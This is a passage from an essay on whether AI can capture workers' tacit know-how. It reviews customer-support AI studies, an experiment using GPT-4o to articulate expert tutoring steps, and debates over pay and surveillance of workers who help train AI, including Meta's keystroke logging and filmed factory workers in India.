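The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), the customer-support study whose headline results Ide cites. It covers 5,172 agents, mostly from the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions about software. The developer trained a language model on past chats, labelled by outcomes such as whether the agent had solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The model could thus pick up habits that are hard to write down as rules, such as when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer. During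 a chat, it suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore, and they followed 38% of the suggestions on average.

The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour with the AI. New agents with the AI performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain in productivity, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Managers chose which agents got the AI first, so the comparison was not fully random, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

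Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used software outages to test whether agents had learned anything. During outages, agents who had used the AI still finished chats faster than before they had it, and the gain grew with months of use. Agents who had mostly ignored the suggestions showed no gain. This is more encouraging than the result for the Norwegian colonoscopy doctors, who did not clearly keep their improvement. But outages were rare, and the data from them record only how long chats took, not whether the agent solved the problem.

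Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a similar assistant in a large randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. On average, agents became faster and received better ratings, but customers were as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days. Weaker agents gained most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers returned with the same problem. These agents spent longer away from each conversation when they used the assistant, so Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

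Ni and colleagues suggest adapting the rollout to agents' skill and giving feedback to top performers whose work the assistant disrupts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best agents followed more suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. They worry that if such agents stop working out their own answers, later versions of the AI may have less to learn from. They saw no sign of this during the study, but it could take years to appear.

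### Can a model explain what experts cannot?

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared interviews and records directly. They used examples from online maths lessons in which a child had made a mistake and both a novice tutor and an expert had written a reply. The researchers gave 320 examples to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to write down the steps in the experts' thinking. They then gave people who had never tutored maths either these steps or three steps developed from interviews with four expert tutors.

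Each of the 456 participants replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and caring they were. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts'.

| Guidance for the novices | Gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| Three steps from expert interviews | 0.43 points |
| AI's steps, written without the examples | 0.48 points |
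| AI's steps from the examples, limited to three | 0.46 points |
| AI's steps from the examples, with no limit | −0.09 points |

The last group scored about as well as the experts. Its guidance included acknowledging the pupil's effort and ending with encouragement, whereas the experts' framework mentioned encouragement only as one of many options. About four-fifths of the group's advantage over the interview-based guidance came from higher scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness could be due to chance. GPT-4o may also give higher scores to the kind of advice it writes. Cho and colleagues repeated the scoring of AI-written replies with other models and had human tutors rate a sample, but nobody tested whether the pupils learned more maths.

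The experiment is still a serious challenge to the view that tacit knowledge cannot be captured. Even if experts know more than they can explain, an observer can sometimes put some of the rest into words. A model can compare hundreds of decisions and find a regularity that no expert thought to mention. The customer-support AI passed on some such regularities without stating them.

How far this applies to a factory depends on what its records contain. A chat log holds nearly everything the agent and the customer knew about each other, and often shows whether the problem was solved. A detergent line's log might contain the speed and the error codes but omit the foam's appearance or an unusual noise. If an operator slowed the line because of the noise, a model's data would include the change of speed but not the reason for it. More sensors could help, but they would also increase the surveillance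 that someone used a sticker to resist.

*IM-Chat* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to injection moulding, in which a machine presses molten plastic into a mould. Its assistant combines manuals with a model trained on factory data to infer suitable machine settings from conditions such as temperature and humidity. Knowing which settings suit which conditions is close to the tuning knowledge that the detergent operators found hard to share. Such a model could preserve good settings after an expert retires, but an operator who receives only the settings does not learn how the expert found them.

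Records also become less useful when work changes. The customer-support AI made no suggestion when it had too few examples of a problem. It saved the most time on moderately rare problems, which an individual agent seldom meets but the firm has seen often. A fault nobody has seen before still requires someone who can reason about the machine. A company that trains fewer such people because it has recorded know-how may cope better with familiar faults but worse with new ones.

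### Who gains from recorded know-how

An operator who is the only one able to fix a machine has some power over the employer. Managers at the detergent factories suspected that some operators hid their knowledge for this reason, while one operator blamed such an accusation on a misunderstanding. An operator who does keep a trick to himself may be acting sensibly, because writing it down would make him easier to replace, while the company would benefit every time someone used it.

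The AI learned from customer-support agents without their having to write anything extra. Top performers supplied many of its best examples but gained little from its suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may need to pay people for helping to train a model. They had no data on individual pay, but managers told them that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's income and that firms often raise the targets when too many agents reach them. An agent could therefore help to train the AI and then face a higher target as a result.

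The AI could reduce or increase the number of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the firm could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours, but better service might lead more customers to ask for help, which would create work. Fewer new agents left the firm once they had the AI, perhaps because customers treated them better.

Some companies now record workers to train AI. In April 2026, Meta told its American staff that it would log their keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks and take screenshots, because its models needed examples of how people use computers. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that Meta's chief technology officer told an employee there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop. More than 1,500 employees signed a petition. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that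 Meta then let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. On 22 June, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* (Washenko, 2026) reported that Meta was pausing the programme because sensitive data had become visible throughout the company.

Meta also announced in April that it would cut about 10% of its workforce, and did so in May. Employees had good reason to connect the cuts to the recordings, since the same executive had described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" and people direct and review them. The timing does not show that the recordings replaced anyone, and accounts conflict on whether the data trained a model at all.

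Workers with less bargaining power may not know why they are being filmed. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, India, where Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons with a camera on her head. She works six days a week for $90 a month, about 40 cents an hour. She had worn the camera three times before a reporter told her the footage would train robots. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology's effects on people, calls the unexplained filming exploitation. Some other Indian workers sign up to be filmed and are paid by the hour for it.

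Kirubakaran's job may be safe for some time. Kapoor and the head of Objectways, a company in Karur that sells such recordings to AI developers, expect robots in India to cost more than people. But the recordings can still be valuable to developers elsewhere, so a low risk of replacement is no reason to withhold an explanation or payment.

Hourly pay is simple, but it pays an expert the same for a rare solution as for routine work. Paying for each entry would encourage people to submit trivial ones. The car-parts plant near Naples avoids this by paying only for suggestions it adopts. A factory could instead pay operators each time a colleague used their solution, but it would have to record who wrote what. The detergent operators had agreed with the researchers to keep authors anonymous. This protected the operators from being judged by their entries but would have made such payments impossible.
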